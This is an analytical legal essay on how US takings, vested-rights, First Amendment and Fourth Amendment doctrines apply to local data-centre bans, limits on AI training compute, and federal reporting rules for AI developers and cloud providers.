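- how far the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner had reasonably counted on when it put money in;
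- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a general programme that distributes benefits and burdens.

The railway could keep using the station as it had for 65 years, and it could transfer its unused building rights to some nearby sites. The Court also refused to treat the air above the station as a separate piece of property that the city had taken in full.

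*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) applied similar reasoning to temporary building bans. Planners had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they studied how to keep the water clear. Landowners argued that *Lucas* entitled them to payment because they had lost all use of their land for that period. Six justices disagreed, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. They held that *Penn Central* governs such bans, though Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that one lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

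### The three factors applied to a data-centre ban

A company that owns farmland and has not started building may suffer an enormous economic loss from a rule and still not be entitled to payment. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a district where a man owned a clay pit and kilns. He said the ban had cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of 92.5 per cent. Judges still cite the case to show how much value an owner can lose without being paid.

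A moratorium costs an owner less if the project can resume afterwards. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a one-year delay lowers a project's present value by about 9 per cent, and a 32-month delay by about 22 per cent. AI developers can argue that their losses are greater, because during a delay they may lose their place in the queue for electricity and their prospective tenants may go elsewhere.

A company's investment expectations support its claim if it has bought land already zoned for data centres, obtained permits and begun to build. They help much less if it bought farmland and hoped for a zoning change. An operator whose data centre is already running has the strongest case, because the Court in *Penn Central* gave great weight to the owner's existing use. Even that operator can move its chips and perhaps sell the building as a warehouse, so its main loss may be the grid connection.

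The character of the action usually favours the government. A countywide ban on one kind of building resembles ordinary zoning, which the Supreme Court has accepted since 1926. If a law targets a single project, the developer can argue that it makes one company pay for something that benefits everyone. A size limit still lets the owner build a smaller data centre, so the loss is harder to call total than it would be under a complete ban.

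### RCM Hill v. Hill County

On 12 May 2026, Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres, power plants and large batteries outside the towns. Fifteen days later the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court. Its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026) describes plans for a 1,235-megawatt data centre on more than 800 acres. The company did not own the land, but it had spent nearly $1m, partly to obtain contracts to buy it for more than $80m. It alleged that the moratorium exposed the county to more than $100m in liability.

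The company argued first that the county had no power to act. Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives them, expressly or by necessary implication, while larger cities with home rule have a general police power. The complaint cites a 2023 opinion in which the state attorney general found that another county could not impose a moratorium on solar power. It also quotes the county judge, who heads Hill County's governing board, as calling the measure "illegal" shortly before he voted for it. The county's lawyer had also advised the board that the measure was illegal.

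RCM Hill bases its takings claim on the price of the land. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre, but the county's tax appraisers valued most of the site at $7,100 as farmland. The company said its right to buy was therefore worth less than nothing. It also feared losing its place in a one-time study by the state's grid operator, which required developers to confirm by July that they had every discretionary approval they needed. The company said missing the study could delay the project by a year or more.

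The county repealed the moratorium on 4 June to protect taxpayers from potential liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). Developers must instead supply information about water, traffic and noise and notify nearby residents. The law firm K&L Gates suggests in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the repeal appears to confirm the company's view of county power, but adds that the county's authority for the new process is also in doubt. The repeal was a political decision made before any judge had ruled on the claims, and RCM Hill's suit remained active afterwards.

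Repeal does not automatically end a takings claim. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government that withdraws a rule must still pay for the period when the rule took property. But this moratorium lasted 23 days, and the July deadline had not yet passed. The farmland kept its agricultural value, and a fall from $100,000 to $7,100 an acre is almost the same percentage loss that the brickyard's owner suffered without compensation.

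It is also unclear what property RCM Hill lost. The landowners still had their land, and the Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that a buyer has no right to payment when the government merely frustrates its contract, as it did there by requisitioning a steelmaker's output. RCM Hill could try to show that investors would have paid far more for its contracts and grid application than it had spent. But compensation for a temporary taking covers the value of the property during that period and usually excludes lost business profits.

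The company's two main arguments are that the county lacked the power to act and that it owes compensation for a taking. These conflict somewhat, because a takings claim normally assumes that the government had the power to act. The company argues in its complaint that the county owes compensation anyway. The argument about power is stronger, but after the repeal the company may win little more with it than a declaration that it was right.

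### The Nashville suit and unequal treatment

DC BLOX paid about $23m for two parcels next to the Nashville Zoo, where it planned to build a data centre. On 21 July 2026, the council of Metro, Nashville's combined city and county government, adopted a moratorium on data-centre permits. The moratorium ends on 1 December, according to Akers in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium*. The company sued in August.

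In October Judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine of DC BLOX's claims over a proposed Nashville data center. He gave the company 21 days to revise three of them, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*. He could not evaluate the constitutional claims because it was unclear what property the company said it had lost. *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the company had been inconsistent on this point.

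DC BLOX owned its land, but owning land does not entitle anyone to build a data centre on it. A company that claims a right to a permit must show that state law gave officials no choice about issuing one. Judge Richardson left five claims about Tennessee law to the state courts, so his decision does not establish that a moratorium can never be a taking.

The judge did reject DC BLOX's equal protection argument. An owner can bring such a claim alone, as a "class of one", if officials deliberately treat it worse than others in the same position without a rational reason. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner and only 15 feet from her neighbours. DC BLOX compared itself with another developer, RadiusDC, but the judge found that the two companies were not in the same position because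 the moratorium covered zoning, grading and building permits but not the trade permits at issue for RadiusDC.

Quantum Park, a developer in Loudoun County, Virginia, may have a closer comparison. It wants at least $184m because county supervisors refused its application in October 2026 after approving a data centre across the street in March 2025. Both sites came under the same 1998 zoning approvals, according to Fox 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*. The company blames "the fickle wind of politics". These are only allegations, and under rational-basis review the county could answer that a second data centre adds to noise and load on the grid.

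A landowner need not wait indefinitely for officials to decide before suing. SW Nashville, which owns an empty site in Nashville, had filed a building application that met the zoning rules, but the city's metropolitan government had kept a hold on development there since mid-2022. In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't* (August 2026), Judge Hermandorfer wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the takings and due process claims were ready for a court to hear. The court reversed the dismissal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), but did not decide whether the hold was a taking. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Tennessee and Ohio.

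### Prologis v. Trenton and vested rights

State law often gives a developer a vested right to finish a project under the old zoning rules if the rules change after the project has reached a certain stage. In many states, the developer must first have a valid permit and have spent substantial money in good faith. Ohio can protect a developer earlier. Its Supreme Court held in *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960) that an owner who had applied for a permit in compliance with existing zoning was entitled to it, even though the city later changed the rules.

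On 3 November 2026 about 80 per cent of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a charter amendment banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Prologis was already building one designed for 250 megawatts. The city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and the company had spent $31m by June 2026 and $42.3m in all, according to WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*. Prologis sued in federal court on 12 November, asking the court to declare the ban unconstitutional and prevent the city from using it to stop the project.

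Prologis has a stronger vested-rights claim than the developers in Hill County or Nashville, because it has permits, a partly finished building and a certificate issued almost a year before the vote. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the city rejected a neighbour's appeal against the site plan in June. The residents' lawyers argue that a charter amendment overrides ordinary zoning rules and requires the city to revoke the certificate. A charter outranks city ordinances but not the federal Constitution, and Prologis says its right to build is property that due process protects.

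The popular vote does not make the amendment invalid. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld another Ohio city's rule that voters had to approve every zoning change. A general law also does not require a hearing for each owner. Revoking one company's certificate, however, would normally entitle that company to a hearing. In a 1998 dispute over an apartment complex in Cuyahoga Falls, the Ohio Supreme Court held that residents could hold referendums on laws but not on administrative decisions such as approving a site plan. The Trenton amendment is written as a general law, but Prologis can point out that the residents want to use it immediately to cancel an approval.

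Residents have asked to join the case because they doubt that Trenton will defend the amendment properly. City officials had tried to keep it off the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered them to include it, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). The city says it will defend the suit. As of late November, the court hearing the suit had not ruled on Prologis's claims, and construction was continuing.

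If Prologis could not prove a vested right, it might still argue that the cap was a taking. The company's $42.3m of spending would count heavily as an investment-backed expectation, but the city would reply that the site could still hold a 25-megawatt data centre or another industrial building.

Rulings elsewhere show that the stage of a project often matters more than the money spent. *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (Beck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium. The developer had spent $11m on a 750-megawatt project and claimed vested rights. DC BLOX had spent twice as much in Nashville, but on 3 December the city's zoning appeals board decided that the company had no vested right to use the old rules. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed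 data center* reports that the board overruled the city's zoning administrator, who had classified the project as a warehouse because most of the building would store computers.

A developer who mainly wants to build has good reason to argue that it has vested rights or that the local government lacked power to act, rather than rely on a takings claim. Under *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), property owners can sue for compensation directly in federal court, but judges generally will not block a taking if the owner can obtain payment later. A developer with a different claim may still have to wait to build. On 9 November a Missouri judge refused to suspend Springfield's moratorium because the developer had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). In October, plaintiffs connected with the same developer won an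 injunction against Benton County's moratorium.

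## Whether limits on computing are limits on speech

Most developers who sue over data-centre bans rely on property rights, due process or the limits of local power. Hexa Builders, a developer in New Jersey, also argues that a ban restricts free speech. If a court agreed, the township would have to meet heightened scrutiny instead of showing only that the ban could serve a legitimate aim. Such a ruling could matter beyond one site, because more than 100 New Jersey towns have adopted bans, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Bridgewater joins over 100 New Jersey towns in data center bans*. Companies could also make free-speech arguments against caps on AI training, reporting rules and duties to host customers.

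### Hexa Builders v. Monroe Township

Hexa bought about 170 acres of farmland in Monroe Township for $5m in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The township changed its plan for the site in March 2025 to allow data centres, and in January 2026 its planning board approved two warehouses there. Residents kept objecting that a data centre might follow. The council shelved a draft ordinance on noise, water use and other effects, and on 22 April it banned data centres throughout the township. Two weeks before the vote, Hexa had applied to turn the larger warehouse into a data centre. The board rejected that application as incomplete on 12 May, the day before the ban took effect.

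Hexa sued in June, seeking more than $300m for losing the use of its land as a data centre. The township moved the case to federal court in July. One of the twenty counts describes data centres as "a medium of expression" and alleges that banning them burdens the speech of everyone in the country. *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* (Janoski, 2026) reports that Hexa does not claim that officials restricted the company's own speech. Its lawyers point instead to email, text messages, social media and the future uses of AI.

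The township's lawyer answered that the ordinance regulates a type of building and has nothing to do with any speaker or message, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026). Ronald Chen, a law professor at Rutgers, told Janoski that Hexa's theory would extend First Amendment protection to virtually every utility that even remotely helps people communicate.

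On 10 November, outside groups filed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of non-parties. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that led the effort, argues that data centres are general-purpose infrastructure and that building or running one expresses nothing. It adds that Hexa has no tenant for the building. The Open Markets Institute and five law professors were among those who joined the brief, according to the privacy group EPIC. As of mid-November, Judge Edward Kiel had not ruled on the free-speech claim.

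McKillop (2026) points out in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* that one clause of the ban makes it a violation even to apply for approval of a data centre. This clause restricts speech more directly than the rest of the ban, because an application is a request to the government and the First Amendment expressly protects the right to petition. A court could strike out the clause and leave the ban on building in place.

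### Source code, ink and paper

The best precedents for Hexa's side began with encryption software. Export rules in the 1990s required Daniel Bernstein, a professor, to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. People write and read programs as source code, which a computer must translate into object code before running. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to state and test ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

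The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor's challenge to the same rules, and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes machines do things.

A cap on computing capacity does not stop anyone from publishing code, so a developer challenging one also needs a precedent about the materials that speakers use. *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) concerned a special tax on the ink and paper used in publications. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of these supplies each year, and one newspaper company paid about two-thirds of the tax collected in 1974. The Supreme Court struck the tax down without finding that legislators meant to censor anyone. Justice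 Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a government can threaten the press with a burden that falls on the press alone, while a tax on every business would provoke wider opposition. Minnesota could have raised the same money through a general tax.

An AI developer could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs ink and paper, so a special tax on AI training resembles Minnesota's tax on those supplies. The comparison works only if AI models produce speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that they do, because people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. The courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined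 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Hexa can cite a precedent from its own part of New Jersey in which a zoning rule violated the First Amendment. The borough of Mount Ephraim barred all live entertainment and prosecuted the owners of an adult bookshop for offering nude dancing. In *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981), the Supreme Court overturned their convictions because the borough had not justified excluding a whole category of protected expression. Hexa's situation differs because the expression in Mount Ephraim took place on the premises, while a resident of Monroe can send the same email through a data centre in Virginia.

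### Bookshops, draft cards and printed guns

The closest precedent for Monroe Township is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). After a sheriff's deputy saw sex acts and solicitation in an adult bookshop near Buffalo, officials tried to close the building for a year under New York's nuisance law. The state's highest court ruled that this would restrict too much speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the nuisance law applied to any building used for prostitution, and that the owners could sell the same books elsewhere.

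Burger said that a law aimed at something other than speech still needs First Amendment review if expressive conduct drew the penalty, or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax did. A data-centre ban fits neither description well. Newspaper ink ends up in newspapers, but a single data centre may process payrolls, medical scans, weather forecasts and chatbot conversations. AI chips also have varied uses, including predicting the shapes of proteins.

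If a judge nevertheless decided that running a data centre was partly expressive, the township could rely on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the *O'Brien* test, a law that regulates conduct may restrict speech incidentally if:

- the government has the power to pass it;
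- it serves an important interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it restricts no more speech than the interest requires.

Concerns about noise, water and electricity would satisfy the second and third conditions. Hexa would focus on the fourth, because the township had drafted noise and cooling standards that the company said it would meet. But the Supreme Court has since explained that the government need not choose the least restrictive rule, as long as its interest would be served less effectively without the law.

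A recent decision about 3D-printed guns also weakens the argument from code. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of the code communicates ideas in a way the amendment protects, which excludes purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with music because playing a score is always expressive, while a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also borrowed the example of a bank robbery, which is not protected speech even though it may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

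The company lost because it had not explained which of its files communicated ideas and how. Judge Kiel must follow this ruling in the Monroe case, and Hexa has even less expression to identify because it is defending a building, not a program. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as partly good for technology companies, because the Third Circuit accepted for the first time that code can qualify for protection.

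The Supreme Court may take up the issue. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only when there are further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). A win for the company would help people who publish AI models more than people who want to run them, because a limit on computing capacity restricts only instructions sent to a computer. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit treated code exchanged between programmers as speech but held that instructions sent to a computer never are.

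### Caps on buildings and caps on training

The more a rule depends on what a computer's output says, the harder it becomes to defend.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| No building may draw more than 25 megawatts | *Arcara* | Rational basis |
| No data centre may draw more than 25 megawatts | *Arcara*, though owners would cite *Minneapolis Star* | Probably rational basis |
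| Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations | *O'Brien* or *Minneapolis Star* | Unsettled, perhaps intermediate scrutiny |
| Nobody may train a large model that criticises vaccines | *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* | Strict scrutiny, if the output is speech |

An inspector can enforce a megawatt limit by reading an electricity meter, without knowing what the computers are doing. To enforce the rule about vaccines, the inspector would have to read the model's answers. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an Arizona town's rules that let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. It did so because the rules depended on what each sign said, even though the town did not object to the church's message.

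A limit on training operations is harder to classify. It applies regardless of what a model says, but only to people who make AI models, many of which produce text. Much would depend on why the legislature adopted it. If the aim was to stop AI agents from breaking into computer networks, the government could compare the limit to the ban on DVD-unlocking software, which the Second Circuit upheld because of what the software did. A court would be much more suspicious of a limit meant to stop models from persuading voters, because the harm would come from the ideas themselves. A limit meant to stop models from giving instructions for making a weapon would fall somewhere in between. No court appears to have decided whether training an AI model is speech.

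A size limit also helps the government's case because larger facilities make more noise and use more electricity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in August 2026 the borough of Collingswood, New Jersey, went beyond large data centres and banned "computing nodes", small units in homes and shops that supply computing capacity to others for payment. Collingswood would find it harder to show that each unit strains the grid, though under rational-basis review it might not have to. State "right to compute" laws may protect the owners of these units better than the First Amendment does.

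### Cloud providers that turn customers away

A provider may argue that a law making it serve every lawful customer limits its speech, because choosing customers is a form of speech. Its best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company such as Facebook expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. Texas could not change the mix of posts merely because it thought the companies were biased.

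A cloud provider does not usually arrange its customers' content for an audience. People who visit a website seldom know who owns the servers, and they do not see the site alongside others the provider hosts. A court would probably find *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) a better comparison. In that case, law schools objected to a federal law that cut funding to universities that kept military recruiters off campus. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the schools were not speaking when they hosted recruiters, and that they remained free to criticise the military.

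A cloud provider's free-speech claim would be stronger if the provider ran a curated catalogue of AI models and a state ordered it to list one it had rejected. The claim would be stronger still if the state tried to change the answers of the provider's own chatbot. But a provider that refuses to serve a start-up because a favoured partner wants the same chips is making a business decision that expresses no message. The Vanderbilt proposal for equal treatment of cloud customers mostly concerns such refusals.

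*Moody* also makes it hard to challenge such a law before anyone has enforced it. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at news feeds, without considering how the laws affected other services, such as direct messages. To get a speech law struck down entirely, a company must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its valid ones. A cloud provider would probably fail, since most of its customers want storage or processing that has nothing to do with the provider's opinions. It would do better to wait and challenge an order to host a particular customer. No court seems to have decided whether *Moody* protects a provider that drops a customer over content, as Amazon did with Parler.

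### Laws that forbid hosting a named service

In 2024, Congress made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States, including through app stores and cloud hosting, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted the speech of TikTok and its users. They applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data about 170 million Americans.

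Congress had also worried that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. A law based on that concern alone would be closer to regulating content. The justices avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law anyway to protect data. They also stressed that their reasoning was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and a foreign adversary's control. That reasoning would give much less support to a ban on hosting an American company.

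Suppose Congress barred American cloud providers from hosting the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If DeepSeek ran the service itself and could see what users typed, *TikTok* would support the ban. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an American company can run one on its own servers without sending any data to China. The government would need another reason to forbid that. Hidden security flaws might be enough, but a ban based on objections to the model's answers about Taiwan would probably face strict scrutiny. A cloud provider could also try to bring its own free-speech claim, which the Supreme Court did not consider in *TikTok* because no hosting company had sued.

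### Facts and opinions in reports to the government

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so providers could object to reporting duties. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

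Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies this test to the know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. She concludes that the government could require providers to report a customer's name, address and method of payment, and that a training run using a certain amount of compute took place. Providers already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Whether collecting it for the government amounts to a search is a separate issue. *Zauderer* does not require a rule to work perfectly, which would answer a provider's objection that a foreign hacker could escape notice by splitting a large job into small ones.

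The proposed rule also covered models that could help someone carry out malicious cyber activity. To report such models, a provider might have to judge what a customer's model could do and which activities count as malicious. Lu thinks a court could treat that judgement as opinion and apply a stricter test. If the customer had encrypted its data, the provider might also have to build new inspection tools, adding to the burden.

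A 2024 ruling by the Ninth Circuit supports her distinction. California had required online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on what was harmful. But a reporting requirement cannot be unconstitutional just because it calls for judgement, since securities law has long required public companies to describe the risks they face. Whether a model can write working malware is closer to an engineering question than to a dispute about what children should read. Reporting rules would be less open to a First Amendment challenge if regulators specified the test and asked companies only for the score.

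*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) identifies California as an early test case for a wider group of rules that make AI companies disclose information. The California disputes may not settle the law for cloud providers. A developer that must publish a statement about its model has a stronger free-speech claim than a provider that must send customer records to an agency in confidence, because the public may take the published statement for the developer's own view. No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to a requirement to report computing use.

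### Orders to write code

Many cloud customers keep their own encryption keys, and some use hardware that hides data from the provider even while a program is running. A government might order the provider to build a way around these protections to find out what a customer is training. Lu argues that this order would compel speech because engineers would have to write code that contradicted the company's values and its promises to customers.

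Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after a federal judge ordered it to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) unlock an iPhone that a gunman in San Bernardino, California, had used. The FBI wanted Apple to write new software that would disable some of the phone's protections. Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order, but the dispute ended without a final ruling when the FBI found another way into the phone, and no court has settled the question since.

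*Defense Distributed* makes the argument harder to win, at least in the states under the Third Circuit. A tool that unlocks data communicates nothing to a human reader, and the provider could say publicly that it had built the tool under protest. Governments also often require particular product features, and a car maker is not speaking when it installs a seat-belt alarm. Apple's supporters had a narrower argument that avoids part of this difficulty. An iPhone accepts only software with Apple's digital signature, and they argued that forcing Apple to sign the code would force it to say, falsely, that it approved of the code.

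An order to change an AI model may be easier to challenge than an order to write a decryption tool, because people read what the model produces. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that the government likewise could not force Anthropic to build a version of its Claude model that would assist with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic has separately claimed that officials punished it for its speech. Özden's argument is harder to apply to a model that guides a weapon, because the model may produce only target coordinates, which look more like functional code than like a website celebrating a marriage.

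## Reporting duties and the protection against searches

A reporting rule can survive a free-speech challenge because it requires only plain facts, yet still violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Since 2023 the US government has tried two ways of finding out who is training large AI models. One required developers to report on themselves, and the other would have required cloud providers to report on their customers.

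### Reports from AI developers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. According to the Federal Register (2024), companies had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from intruders;
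- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order's provisional thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

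The department relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, for legal authority. Title VII lets the president demand reports and inspect records to study whether American industry can support national defence. (Title I separately lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.) The department reasoned that makers of aircraft, tanks and security software would come to depend on AI models, so it needed to know who could build those models and how reliable the models were.

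The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports on each company's recent activity and its plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. No court had decided whether Title VII supports continuous reporting on commercial AI models, and a later president could try again as long as Congress keeps that title in force.

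### Reports from cloud providers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have made every American cloud provider find out whether its customers were American. The text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) also covers each customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who control it or own at least 25 per cent. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule would have required nothing more. A foreign customer would have had to supply its name, address, contact and payment details, and the locations where it would use the service. The provider would also have had to log the IP address, date and time of each access to the account. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

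The proposal would also have required a provider to report a training run and the customer's identity if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. It left the technical threshold to later rules. Until the department set one, the 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of the size described above. As in export law, "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, and officials could infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore could not safely have ignored a foreign customer that rented tens of thousands of chips for months.

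The proposal in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is not currently binding. A tracker's entry for it showed no final rule as of February 2026. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the basis for the training reports, but the customer checks rest on an order he issued in January 2021. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, he extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year. Whether emergency powers can support such a rule at all is also disputed.

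### Whose information it is

A developer required to report on its own training has a weak Fourth Amendment claim. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected when the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to show that they were obeying an earlier decree. The Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports from a corporation if it has the authority to request them, the demand is clear and the information is reasonably relevant. Questions about training plans and security measures would probably meet this test. An order to hand over model weights would be much harder to defend as a request for a report.

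When a provider must report on a customer, both may object, and courts consider their rights separately. The cloud proposal largely avoided the customer's claim by covering foreigners. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not restrict American agents who searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Lower courts have generally applied similar reasoning to foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. An American customer could object if Congress or a state extended the reporting duty to domestic training.

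The closest precedent for such a domestic rule comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks identify their customers, keep copies of many cheques and report large cash transactions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld these duties six to three. It held that keeping a record was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see it. It upheld the cash reports because the banks had taken part in the transactions themselves and businesses have no unlimited right to secrecy. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, warned that a much wider reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial records can reveal a person's beliefs and associations.

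The depositors in that case could not challenge the cash reports because they had not shown that any report concerned them. Two years later, the Court ruled on customers' rights using a test it had developed after *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls from a telephone booth. Under that test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

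In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information and accepted the risk that the bank would pass it on. The Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). These cases established the third-party doctrine, under which people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business.

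### Phone locations and cloud files

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to the location records that phone companies collect when a phone connects to a cell tower. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's records without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed so much about a person's life and nobody could take part in modern society without producing them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

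The case behind the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant that ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users. Officers chose nine of them and obtained two hours of location data on each, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked Google to name three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

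On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to matter. She wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on how much officers obtain or what they find. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

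Justice Neil Gorsuch provided the sixth vote but would abandon the *Katz* test. He asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie, and noted that Chatrie's agreement with Google called it "your information" and let him edit, export or delete it. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent, asked why a phone's location should receive more protection than bank records, which can also show that someone has visited a psychiatrist or donated to a church.

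The holding is limited to phone location data, and *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each stage, so police may still be able to use geofence warrants. Officers can also act without a warrant in an emergency. Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence requests.

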